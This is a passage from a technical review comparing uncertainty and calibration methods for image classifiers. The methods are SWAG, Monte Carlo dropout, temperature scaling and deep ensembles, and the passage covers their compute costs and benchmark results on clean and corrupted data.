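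Seligmann and colleagues set SWAG up differently in their WILDS study. They used no special learning-rate schedule because the method's inventors had not used one in most of their own experiments. They built the Gaussian from 30 snapshots, or ten on one text task where storage was limited, and averaged ten samples per prediction. On their tissue slides, they collected all 30 snapshots during the last of five epochs. Snapshots taken so close together may span a smaller region of weight space than snapshots from 140 epochs, so results reported for "SWAG" in two papers may come from rather different Gaussians.

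Maddox and colleagues list not needing a validation set as an advantage of SWAG over temperature scaling. Fitting the Gaussian does not require one, but they also advise using validation data to choose the learning rate and the number of samples, so a careful user will probably need one anyway.

### Training, storage and prediction

The table gives each method's computational requirements relative to a single network. The training times for dropout and SWAG come from Seligmann and colleagues' WILDS study, and the numbers of passes come from that study and from Maddox and colleagues.

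| Method | Training time | Copies of the weights stored | Forward passes per prediction | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 1, plus a fit of under a second | 1, plus one number | 1 | Labeled validation data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.0 | 1 | 10 to 50 | Dropout during training |
| SWAG | 1.0 to 1.5 | 22 at rank 20 | 10 to 50 | Batch-norm update for each sample, if the network stores such statistics |
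| Deep ensemble of $M$ networks | $M$ | $M$ | $M$, typically 5 to 10 | – |

In the WILDS study, training one network on the camera-trap photographs took about two and a half hours on an A100 graphics card. SWAG took 1.5 times as long, just under four hours, and an ensemble of five would take twelve and a half. Training the five members in parallel on five cards would take only as long as training one, though the total computation is the same. None of the methods needs much extra memory on the card. Seligmann and colleagues estimate, from analysis rather than measurement, that dropout and SWAG need about as much as a single network, as does an ensemble trained one member at a time.

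SWAG needs the most storage. It keeps the mean of the weights, the mean of their squares and 20 deviations, each as large as the network. A network with 25 million weights takes 100 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so an ensemble of five needs 500 megabytes and SWAG needs 2.2 gigabytes. These files can stay off the graphics card during training.

SWAG also needs more compute than a small ensemble to make predictions. With the usual 30 samples, it needs six times as many passes as an ensemble of five, plus the batch-norm updates. On ImageNet, 30 updates that each use a tenth of the training images add up to three passes over the whole training set. A user can do the updates once and keep the 30 finished networks, but this means storing 30 copies instead of 22.

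Monte Carlo dropout's forward passes do not depend on each other, and Gal and Ghahramani note that running them at the same time makes dropout as fast as a single prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cautions that limited hardware may not allow this, in which case dropout is clearly slower. The same holds for SWAG and deep ensembles. A phone or a car that must classify every video frame may be able to run only one pass per frame, and temperature scaling is the only one of the four methods that works within that limit.

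How much work each method takes also depends on what the user already has. With a finished network and some labeled data, temperature scaling takes almost no extra computation. Monte Carlo dropout needs equally little setup if the network was trained with dropout. SWAG requires some further epochs and access to the training data, and an ensemble of five requires four more full trainings. Maddox and colleagues consider SWAG most useful when training time is scarce but predictions can wait, as with large medical images that don't need to be classified instantly. For a service that trains a model once and then answers millions of requests, an ensemble of five may well use less computation overall than SWAG, because it needs five passes per prediction rather than 30.

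## Comparing the methods on data like the training set

When Maddox and colleagues introduced SWAG in 2019, they compared it with a single network, plain SWA, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used VGG-16, PreResNet-164 and WideResNet-28x10, and repeated most experiments three times. On ImageNet they used one DenseNet-161 and one ResNet-152. Their tables show dropout and temperature scaling each combined with SWA rather than with ordinary training, which makes both stronger competitors. They fitted each temperature on 5,000 labeled images, taken from the training set for CIFAR and from the test images for ImageNet.

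### SWAG, dropout and temperature scaling

Each cell of the table gives NLL first and ECE second. A dash means that the paper has no result.

| Test data and network | Single network | SWA | SWA with dropout | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.129 / 0.017 | 0.108 / 0.009 | 0.109 / 0.009 | 0.106 / 0.008 | 0.112 / 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.796 / 0.048 | 0.668 / 0.068 | 0.650 / 0.057 | 0.613 / 0.022 | 0.608 / 0.011 |
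| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.947 / 0.101 | 0.737 / 0.070 | – | 0.677 / 0.018 | 0.660 / 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.731 / 0.187 | 1.278 / 0.151 | 1.187 / 0.111 | 1.039 / 0.029 | 0.948 / 0.040 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.909 / 0.055 | 0.866 / 0.051 | – | 0.836 / 0.019 | 0.830 / 0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.872 / 0.048 | 0.868 / 0.061 | – | 0.823 / 0.018 | 0.821 / 0.028 |
| STL-10 after training on CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.131 / 0.156 | 1.005 / 0.141 | 0.991 / 0.142 | 0.971 / 0.137 | 0.871 / 0.102 |

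SWAG's best result is on CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet, where it has the lowest NLL and ECE. But about two thirds of its NLL gain over the single network comes from averaging the weights, which SWA also does. SWA raises accuracy from 80.8% to 82.4%, which lowers NLL from 0.796 to 0.668 even though ECE gets worse. Temperature scaling then brings the SWA network's NLL within 0.006 of SWAG's, with one forward pass per prediction instead of 30. Dropout helps much less than either SWAG or temperature-scaled SWA.

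Across eight pairs of familiar dataset and network, including the two CIFAR-10 networks left out of the table, SWAG has the lowest NLL of the five methods shown in seven, while temperature scaling has the lowest ECE in five. Several of these margins are tiny, including both NLL differences on ImageNet. A likely reason the two measures rank the methods differently is that temperature scaling adjusts every prediction by the same rule, whereas SWAG averages sampled networks, which lowers confidence only where they disagree. SWAG can therefore separate doubtful predictions from safe ones a little better, which improves NLL even when it doesn't improve ECE.

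The exception on NLL is the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where SWAG scores 0.112 and plain SWA scores 0.108. The SWA network was already well calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.009, so sampling had little overconfidence to remove.

On CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-164, SWAG had an ECE of 0.059, more than three times that of temperature scaling. A simpler version of SWAG that uses only the diagonal of the covariance had an ECE of 0.024 on the same task. Maddox and colleagues found that this version varies very little along the main directions in which the weights moved during training. The full Gaussian may therefore have been too wide for this network and made it underconfident, but ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

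### The transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10

Temperature scaling had its worst results relative to SWAG on images from a different source. For the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, it lowered the SWA network's ECE only from 0.141 to 0.137, while SWAG reached 0.102. The pattern was the same for the other two networks. With VGG-16, for instance, ECE was 0.208 for SWA, 0.209 after temperature scaling and 0.146 for SWAG.

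The temperature was fitted on CIFAR-10 images, where the WideResNet needed almost no correction. SWAG can become less confident without new labels if its sampled networks disagree more on unfamiliar images, but here its confidence did not fall far enough, and its ECE of 0.102 would be poor on familiar data.

The test measures more than dataset shift, because STL-10 has a class of monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs. Maddox and colleagues counted all ten STL-10 classes, so any label a network gives a monkey is an error. Accuracy fell from about 96% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on STL-10, and the monkeys, a tenth of the test images, explain about half of that drop. They also increase the calibration error. If a network labels them with average confidence 0.8, they add 0.08 to the gap between average confidence and accuracy. SWAG's advantage could come from the nine shared classes, from lower confidence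 on monkeys, or from both.

### SWAG against small ensembles

Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with deep ensembles on only one task, CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-164. The NLL was 0.692 for an ensemble of three networks, 0.660 for one SWAG model, 0.648 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.618 for an ensemble of three SWAG models. The three-network ensemble was more accurate than the single SWAG model (82.1% against 79.9%), so its higher NLL must come from worse probabilities.

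One SWAG model thus performs between an ensemble of three networks and one of five, using about a fifth of the training compute of the larger ensemble. But only SWAG had the benefit of averaged weights. The ensemble members came from ordinary training, which gave single networks an NLL of 0.947, while one SWA network reached 0.737. The paper does not include an ensemble of SWA networks, which would have shown how much of SWAG's result comes from its Gaussian. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that deep ensembles often do somewhat better than SWAG, but take several times as much compute to train.

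A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Maddox and colleagues objected that it lacked a proper comparison with ensembles. The reviewer expected an ensemble that used as much computation as SWAG at prediction time to do substantially better on the test set. After the authors replied, the reviewer still doubted that SWAG would do better where prediction time is the bottleneck, and wanted the paper to include other non-Bayesian baselines.

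Another reviewer asked why one should fit a Gaussian instead of using the saved snapshots as an ensemble. The published paper compares the two for all six CIFAR models. The snapshots did better on VGG-16, with an NLL of 0.898 against SWAG's 0.948 on CIFAR-100. SWAG did better on the two larger networks, partly because its Gaussian is centered on the SWA solution, which is better than a typical snapshot. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, SWAG's NLL was 0.608, against 0.766 for the snapshots.

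### Comparing each method at its own best temperature

One method can have a worse NLL than another simply because its probabilities are uniformly too high or too low, and temperature scaling removes this error. In 2020, Ashukha and colleagues argued that comparing methods without temperature scaling can produce an arbitrary ranking, even among ensembles, whose temperature is usually better than a single network's but still not optimal.

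They propose the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at the method's own best temperature. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, it is

$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{cal}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i^{(T^*)}(y_i)$$

where $p_i^{(T^*)}(y_i)$ is the probability given to the true class after scaling with $T^*$, the temperature that minimizes NLL on separate labeled data. The score treats the model and its temperature as one system.

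To find $T^*$ without giving up training images, they randomly split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on each half and measured the result on the other. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

Their clearest example of a changed ranking is test-time augmentation, in which each network in an ensemble sees its own randomly cropped or flipped version of the image. On ImageNet, this worsened the log-likelihood of deep ensembles when temperature scaling was not used. With temperature scaling, it lowered the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a 50-network ensemble from 0.788 to 0.739. The augmentation had made the ensemble more accurate but miscalibrated, and the log-likelihood without temperature scaling reflected only the miscalibration.

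Temperature scaling also changed how the methods ranked on CIFAR. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, a single network came close to dropout when each used its best temperature, so temperature scaling could have provided much of dropout's apparent advantage. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles ranked first on VGG-16 and the WideResNet only after scaling.

The calibrated score has a limitation for readers interested mainly in calibration, because it removes the error that one temperature can fix, and what remains depends largely on how well the model tells classes apart. Its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, higher than that of the ordinary log-likelihood. The method that scores best on it is a better classifier with better-sorted probabilities, but its advantage in ECE over a temperature-scaled single network may be small.

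### How many networks SWAG and dropout are worth

A difference of 0.02 in NLL is hard to judge, and its importance varies between datasets. Ashukha and colleagues therefore express each method's score as the size of the deep ensemble that would match it. For method $m$ with $k$ samples, the deep ensemble equivalent is

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\bigl\{\,l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ens}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\bigr\}$$

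where $\mathrm{CLL}$ is the calibrated log-likelihood and $\mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ens}}(l)$ is its average for deep ensembles of $l$ networks. They interpolate between whole numbers. If three networks have a calibrated NLL of 0.650 and four have 0.640, a method that scores 0.643 is worth 3.7 networks.

The measurement required training 1,024 separate networks, 128 for each of four architectures on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

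| Dataset and network | Dropout, 100 samples | SWAG, 10 samples | SWAG, 50 samples | SWAG, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | – | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | – | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | – | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
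| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | – | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 1.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

A hundred SWAG samples perform as well as an ensemble of between two and six separately trained networks. In six of the eight cases, an ensemble of five performs better than the hundred samples, with a twentieth of the forward passes. Drawing more samples would not close the gap, since going from 50 to 100 improves performance by the equivalent of at most 0.7 of a network.

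Monte Carlo dropout does little better than a single network. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, 100 random passes had the same calibrated NLL, 0.223, as one pass through a network trained in the same way with dropout switched off. Dropout helped most with the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where 100 passes lowered calibrated NLL from 0.797 to 0.751. SWAG reached 0.614 in that test, and ten separate networks reached 0.595.

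These figures fit reasonably well with the small ensemble comparison in the SWAG paper. On CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-164, interpolating between the paper's results for three and five networks suggests that its 30-sample SWAG model matches an ensemble of about 4.5 networks by ordinary NLL. Ashukha and colleagues' figures imply 2.6 to 3.6 networks by calibrated NLL. The two studies trained their networks differently, but correcting the temperature of miscalibrated ensembles should lower the equivalent number of networks.

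The scores depend on the settings, which Ashukha and colleagues mostly took from earlier papers. They used dropout rates of 0.5 in two layers of VGG-16 and 0.3 in the WideResNet, while Maddox and colleagues used 0.05 before every weight layer. Either choice may be far from the best for calibration. Ashukha and colleagues also left out plain SWA, so a single network with averaged weights may achieve part of SWAG's score. They did not run SWAG or dropout on ImageNet.

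The study also tested snapshot ensembles, which repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during one long training run and save a network at the end of each cycle. On CIFAR, 100 snapshots performed as well as an ensemble of between 6 and 100 separately trained networks, far more than SWAG matched in most cases. But each cycle took 40 epochs, so collecting 100 snapshots took as long as training about 13 networks.

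Test-time augmentation needs no extra training. On ImageNet, averaging one network's predictions over 50 randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image lowered its calibrated NLL from 0.938 to 0.805. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks without augmentation also scored 0.805. The gains were smaller on CIFAR, whose tiny images leave less room for varied crops, and augmentation made some ensembles there slightly worse.

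### Why averaging can make predictions underconfident

Averaging the members' predictions tends to lower confidence, which improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. Suppose half of a set of tissue slides show a tumor, and two networks each rely on a different feature of the slide. Each feature indicates the correct answer 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. Each network gives its answer with confidence 0.8, so both are perfectly calibrated.

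The two networks agree on 68% of the slides, where the average of their probabilities is still 0.8. Their shared answer is correct 94% of the time, because two independent signs that agree are stronger evidence than one. On the other 32%, the networks disagree, and the average probability of 0.5 matches the accuracy. The ensemble is therefore underconfident, with an ECE of 0.096, even though both networks are calibrated.

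Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved a general version for two-class problems. With $Y$ equal to 1 or 0 and $p$ the predicted probability of class 1, they define

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

The first term is the Brier score the model actually gets, and the second is the score it would get if its own probabilities were correct. The difference is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average $\bar{p}$ of $M$ models with equal weights, their result becomes

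$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{DC}(p_m) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_m(p_m)\bigr]$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_m(p_m)$ is the variance of the members' probabilities for the same input. The last term is never negative, so averaging always moves the score toward underconfidence, and it does so more when the members disagree more. In the slide example, the variance is 0.09 on the 32% of slides where the networks disagree, which gives $\mathrm{DC}(\bar{p}) = -2 \times 0.32 \times 0.09 = -0.058$.

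This explains why ordinary deep ensembles are often well calibrated without adjustment. Their members are usually overconfident, and averaging happens to remove roughly the right amount of that overconfidence. Changes in training can upset this balance. Mixup, a common form of data augmentation, trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, which tends to make it less confident. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the ECE rose from 0.073 for one network to 0.124 for an ensemble of four and 0.139 for 15. The Brier score improved with each increase in size, so the larger ensembles were better overall despite their worse calibration.

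With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, combining predictions also worsened calibration for SWAG and dropout. Individual networks sampled from SWAG had an average ECE of 0.033, but their combined prediction had an ECE of 0.055. For dropout, ECE rose from 0.049 to 0.091.

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found the same underconfidence when they combined mixup with BatchEnsemble, an ensemble method that saves compute and memory by sharing most weights between members. AugMix, another augmentation method, did not cause it alone, but AugMix and mixup together did. They also propose a modified mixup, CAMixup, that corrects the bias and keeps mixup's benefit on corrupted images. An ensemble trained with mixup may therefore be no better calibrated than one of its members.

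### Scaling before or after averaging

Temperature scaling can correct an underconfident ensemble if the temperature is fitted to the ensemble's averaged probabilities rather than to each member separately. In the slide example, each network is already calibrated, so scaling them separately changes nothing. Scaling the averaged probabilities with a temperature of 0.5 raises 0.8 to $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2) = 0.94$ and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which makes the ensemble exactly calibrated.

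Rahaman and Thiery compared both orders on the full CIFAR-100 training set without mixup. Accuracy was 70.8% for the single networks and 78.4% for every version of the ensemble.

| Prediction | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, no scaling | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the separately scaled networks | 0.132 | 0.859 |
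| Ensemble scaled after averaging | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Temperature-scaling the members before averaging gave well-calibrated networks but the worst-calibrated ensemble. Scaling after averaging gave the ensemble with the lowest ECE and NLL. The temperature-scaled single networks had an even lower ECE, but their NLL was much higher because they were less accurate. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the averaged predictions was below 1, so scaling made them more confident.

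A third option is to apply one shared temperature to every member before averaging, chosen by the NLL of the whole ensemble. This leaves the members slightly overconfident, so their average is close to calibrated. It performed about as well as scaling after averaging, which has the small advantage of never changing the ensemble's predicted class.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, also concluded from theory and experiments that the final prediction needs calibrating, not the individual members. However, *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that adding temperature scaling to an ensemble had mixed effects, and that averaging alone lowered ECE more consistently than temperature scaling did. Scaling before averaging was again riskier than scaling afterwards, and gave much worse results on a dataset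 of crack paths.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of four or eight networks on CIFAR-10 images, graphs, tabular data and news texts, but did not test SWAG or dropout. With 500 validation images on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's ECE was 0.009 without scaling, 0.012 with a separate temperature for each network and 0.006 with one temperature chosen for the whole ensemble. NLL hardly changed, at 0.129, 0.131 and 0.129. A shared temperature also improved ECE on the tabular data and the texts, but could worsen it on the graphs. The results confirm the earlier advice about order, though the effects were much smaller than on CIFAR-100.

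They got the same improvement on CIFAR-10, from 0.009 to 0.006, without temperature scaling by choosing the penalty on large weights based on the ensemble's NLL instead of a single network's. This led to a slightly weaker penalty. The ensemble became better calibrated even though the average ECE of its members rose from 0.012 to 0.013. Stopping training based on the ensemble's validation score also helped, and temperature scaling then brought no significant further gain.

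The size of the validation set mattered more than these refinements. With 100 images, the average NLL after fitting a shared temperature was 1.05, against 0.13 without scaling, apparently because one run in ten failed badly. Setting aside 20% of the training data for validation avoided that problem but raised the ensemble's error rate from about 4.1% to 4.7%, because each network had less training data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that setting aside 1 to 5% usually worked best.

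## Comparing ensembles, dropout and temperature scaling on corrupted data

Temperature scaling barely helped when Maddox and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, but that was a single shift of unknown size. With corrupted test sets, researchers can increase the shift step by step. Ovadia and colleagues did this in a 2019 benchmark that studies from 2025 and 2026 still follow or cite.

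The study compared a single network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles of ten networks. It also included variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a spread for every weight and then samples networks from them. Two variants that need less computation applied dropout or variational inference to the last layer only. The study did not include SWAG.

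### The 2019 benchmark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, and the ImageNet experiments used the larger ResNet-50. Each dropout prediction was the average of 128 passes through the network. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues used an automated search to choose the learning rate, batch size and dropout rate by log-likelihood on 10,000 unshifted images held out of training. They did not run this search for ImageNet. They tuned nothing on corrupted images, so the results apply to a user who did not foresee the corruption.

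They then tested every method on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, covering 16 types of corruption at five strengths each. The table shows the median across these versions, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier score | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.425 / 0.747 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.733 / 0.914 |
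| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.392 / 0.670 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.726 / 0.899 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.349 / 0.633 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.754 / 0.922 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.299 / 0.572 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.667 / 0.835 |

The ensemble's lead in ECE is largest on the harder versions. At the CIFAR-10 median, dropout and the ensemble are nearly tied, and temperature scaling is close behind. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's ECE is 0.110, while the other two are near 0.18. At the lower quartile, the ensemble is slightly behind, with an ECE of 0.031 against 0.022 for temperature scaling and 0.021 for dropout. A user who expects only slight corruption would therefore gain little calibration from an ensemble, though the Brier score would still improve, from 0.227 with temperature scaling to 0.165.

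On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the single network's median ECE, but a worse Brier score and a worse median NLL (3.05 against 2.91). Its probabilities matched its accuracy better but were less informative about the classes. This may be partly because the dropout rate was not tuned on ImageNet. The ensemble had the best median and upper-quartile Brier scores on both datasets and the highest accuracy under shift.

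Ovadia and colleagues define the Brier score with a division by the number of classes, which would limit it to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, but the values in their tables are far higher and so must be undivided sums. The quartile labels also seem to be reversed in the CIFAR-10 rows for NLL, since the single network's lower quartile is listed as 2.356 and its upper quartile as 0.578. With the labels swapped, the upper-quartile NLL is 2.356 for the single network, 1.685 for temperature scaling, 1.684 for dropout and 1.543 for the ensemble. The medians, which are unaffected, are 1.120, 0.871, 0.771 and 0.653 in the same order.

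### Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails

Temperature scaling removed about 60% of the single network's ECE at the CIFAR-10 median but less than 40% at the upper quartile. A two-class example shows how this happens. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference $d$ between the two scores:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose $d$ is 2.94 for every clean image. The unscaled network then has confidence 0.95. If its accuracy is 0.90, fitting the temperature on clean validation images gives 1.34, which lowers confidence to 0.90.

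When the images are blurred, the network's scores move closer together and $d$ falls to 2.20, but accuracy falls much further, to 0.65. The old temperature lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.84, which is still 0.19 above accuracy. Matching the new accuracy would take a temperature of 3.55, and finding that value requires labeled blurred images.

The fitted temperature corrects for overconfidence on clean data. Corruption adds more overconfidence because accuracy falls faster than confidence, but the temperature stays fixed. An ensemble's confidence, however, can fall without new labels if its members disagree more about blurred images.

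By the same reasoning, temperature scaling should do harm when a network is underconfident on clean data but overconfident on corrupted data. The temperature fitted on clean data is then below 1, so it raises confidence and makes the overconfidence on corrupted data worse.

### Where ensembles did not lead

Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST's test images of handwritten digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unshifted digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. It was less confident than the other methods, and its confident predictions were more often right. Temperature scaling had a worse Brier score under shift than every method except the unscaled single network.

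This ranking did not hold on harder images. To make variational inference work on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to remove batch normalization, apply the method to only some of the layers and tune the starting values carefully. The method's upper-quartile Brier score of 0.604 was then second best, after the ensemble's, but they found it difficult to get working on ImageNet. The last-layer variants were easy to run, but their median ECE on CIFAR-10, about 0.135, was slightly worse than the single network's. Ovadia and colleagues warn against using MNIST to predict how methods will rank on other datasets.

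The other exception is the Criteo dataset, where the task is to predict whether a user will click on an ad. It has 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one, with a probability that they raised in steps. The ensemble had the best Brier score until they replaced about 60% of the values, after which dropout was better.

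Dropout's win matters less than it seems. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so always predicting a click probability of 0.25 gives a Brier score of about 0.375 on the undivided scale. Dropout scored 0.393 and the ensemble 0.395 at the upper quartile of the scrambled datasets, both worse than that constant prediction.

The ensemble did not improve ECE on this dataset, which is a more serious limit on its lead. Median ECE was 0.097 for the single network, 0.100 for the ensemble, 0.085 for dropout and 0.113 for temperature scaling. The ensemble did improve median NLL, from the single network's 0.788 to 0.552, so it made far fewer extreme mistakes. Always predicting 0.25 would give an NLL of about 0.56.

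Temperature scaling made the single network worse on scrambled data by all three measures. This would happen if the network was slightly underconfident on the original data and the fitted temperature was below 1.

### Network width and the number of members

A ten-member ensemble has ten times as many weights as one network, so its lead might come from size alone. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks and dropout networks with twice as many filters per layer. On CIFAR-10 under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals. Doubling the filters multiplies the number of weights by only about four, so the wider networks were still smaller than the ensemble. But if size were the main cause, a fourfold increase should have brought at least part of the improvement.

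They also varied the number of ensemble members, up to 50, and measured the Brier score on increasingly blurred images. Larger ensembles kept improving, but the first five or so members brought most of the gain on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An ensemble of five should therefore come close to the results in the table with half the compute. Dropout also showed diminishing returns after about five passes, far fewer than the 128 used in the main comparison.

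### Later tests of the same methods

The same group of researchers, with others, later built a larger collection of benchmarks, *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021), with code and results for 19 methods on nine tasks, or 83 combinations in all. Google Research's post *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* presents it as a successor to the 2019 benchmark, with more thorough tuning. The methods listed for CIFAR and ImageNet include dropout and deep ensembles but not SWAG. The paper plots accuracy and ECE for eight methods on clean and corrupted ImageNet, but it does not show how the methods rank. Nado and colleagues omitted the legend to keep readers from using the plot to compare particular methods, and refer them to online leaderboards instead.

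Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 part of the 2019 study on a smaller scale. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 75 epochs instead of 200, used four ensemble members and four dropout passes, and ran everything five times. They did not test temperature scaling, and they used corrupted images only at the highest strength.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted |
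|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 2.545 | 55.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 2.054 | 57.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 1.682 | 57.5% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 2.357 | 54.7% |

The first three methods rank in the same order as in 2019. Dropout and the ensemble have almost equal accuracy here, so the ensemble's lower NLL must come from better probabilities. The divergence among the ensemble members' predicted distributions rose from 0.037 on clean images to 0.176 on corrupted ones, while the divergence among the dropout passes rose from 0.022 to 0.088.

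BatchEnsemble, which shares most weights between its members, behaved much like a single network. Its members' disagreement stayed below 0.01 even on corrupted images. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute BatchEnsemble's better results in earlier work largely to bigger networks and longer training, so their own finding may not hold at larger scale.

The size of the remaining errors matters as much as the ranking of the methods. On the most strongly corrupted images, the single network classifies more than half correctly, but its NLL is worse than the 2.30 a model would get by giving all ten classes the same probability. The ensemble does better, but its ECE of 0.206 would still be too high for most applications that rely on confidence. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 78%, while its accuracy is 57.5%.

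### Vision transformers and large-scale pretraining

The networks in these tests were convolutional and were trained only on the task's training set. Many current image classifiers instead start from weights pretrained on a much larger dataset, and many use transformers. These differences change how a single network behaves on corrupted data.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families, but did not test ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. On ImageNet-C, ECE generally rose with corruption strength, but more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. In most families, larger models also kept their calibration better under strong corruption, although they tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean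 images.

They also found that the architectures that were best calibrated on clean images tended to be best calibrated on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such link when they compared methods on a fixed architecture. The two results are compatible because temperature scaling improves calibration only on data like the validation set, whereas a stronger architecture may also be more accurate on corrupted images, which leaves a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy.

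*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones, including ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer. The newer models were underconfident rather than overconfident on clean ImageNet images. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016.

As corruption increased, the older models' ECE rose as usual, while the newer models' ECE fell. The newer models were underconfident on clean images, so although their accuracy still dropped faster than their confidence, this at first brought the two closer together. Temperature scaling on clean data removes this initial underconfidence. For EVA, it raised ECE by 0.018 at corruption strength 4 and by 0.034 at strength 5. Hekler and colleagues did not test ensembles or dropout, but averaging predictions usually lowers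 confidence, so an ensemble of such models could well be even more underconfident on clean images.

This behavior depends on more than architecture. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, a Vision Transformer and a ResNet on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE again rose with the error rate for all four. They suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. Minderer and colleagues had found that the amount of pretraining made little difference. For one ResNet-based model, ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 0.018 and 0.019 whether pretraining used 1.3 million or 300 million images. But they measured this on clean ImageNet images, so the amount of pretraining could still matter for corrupted or unfamiliar ones, and neither study isolates the cause of the robustness.

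Pretrained image encoders were still severely overconfident on corrupted satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classification layer on top of 16 frozen image encoders, 15 of them pretrained, and added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images of four datasets. At the middle strength of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, did not reduce average ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose encoders.

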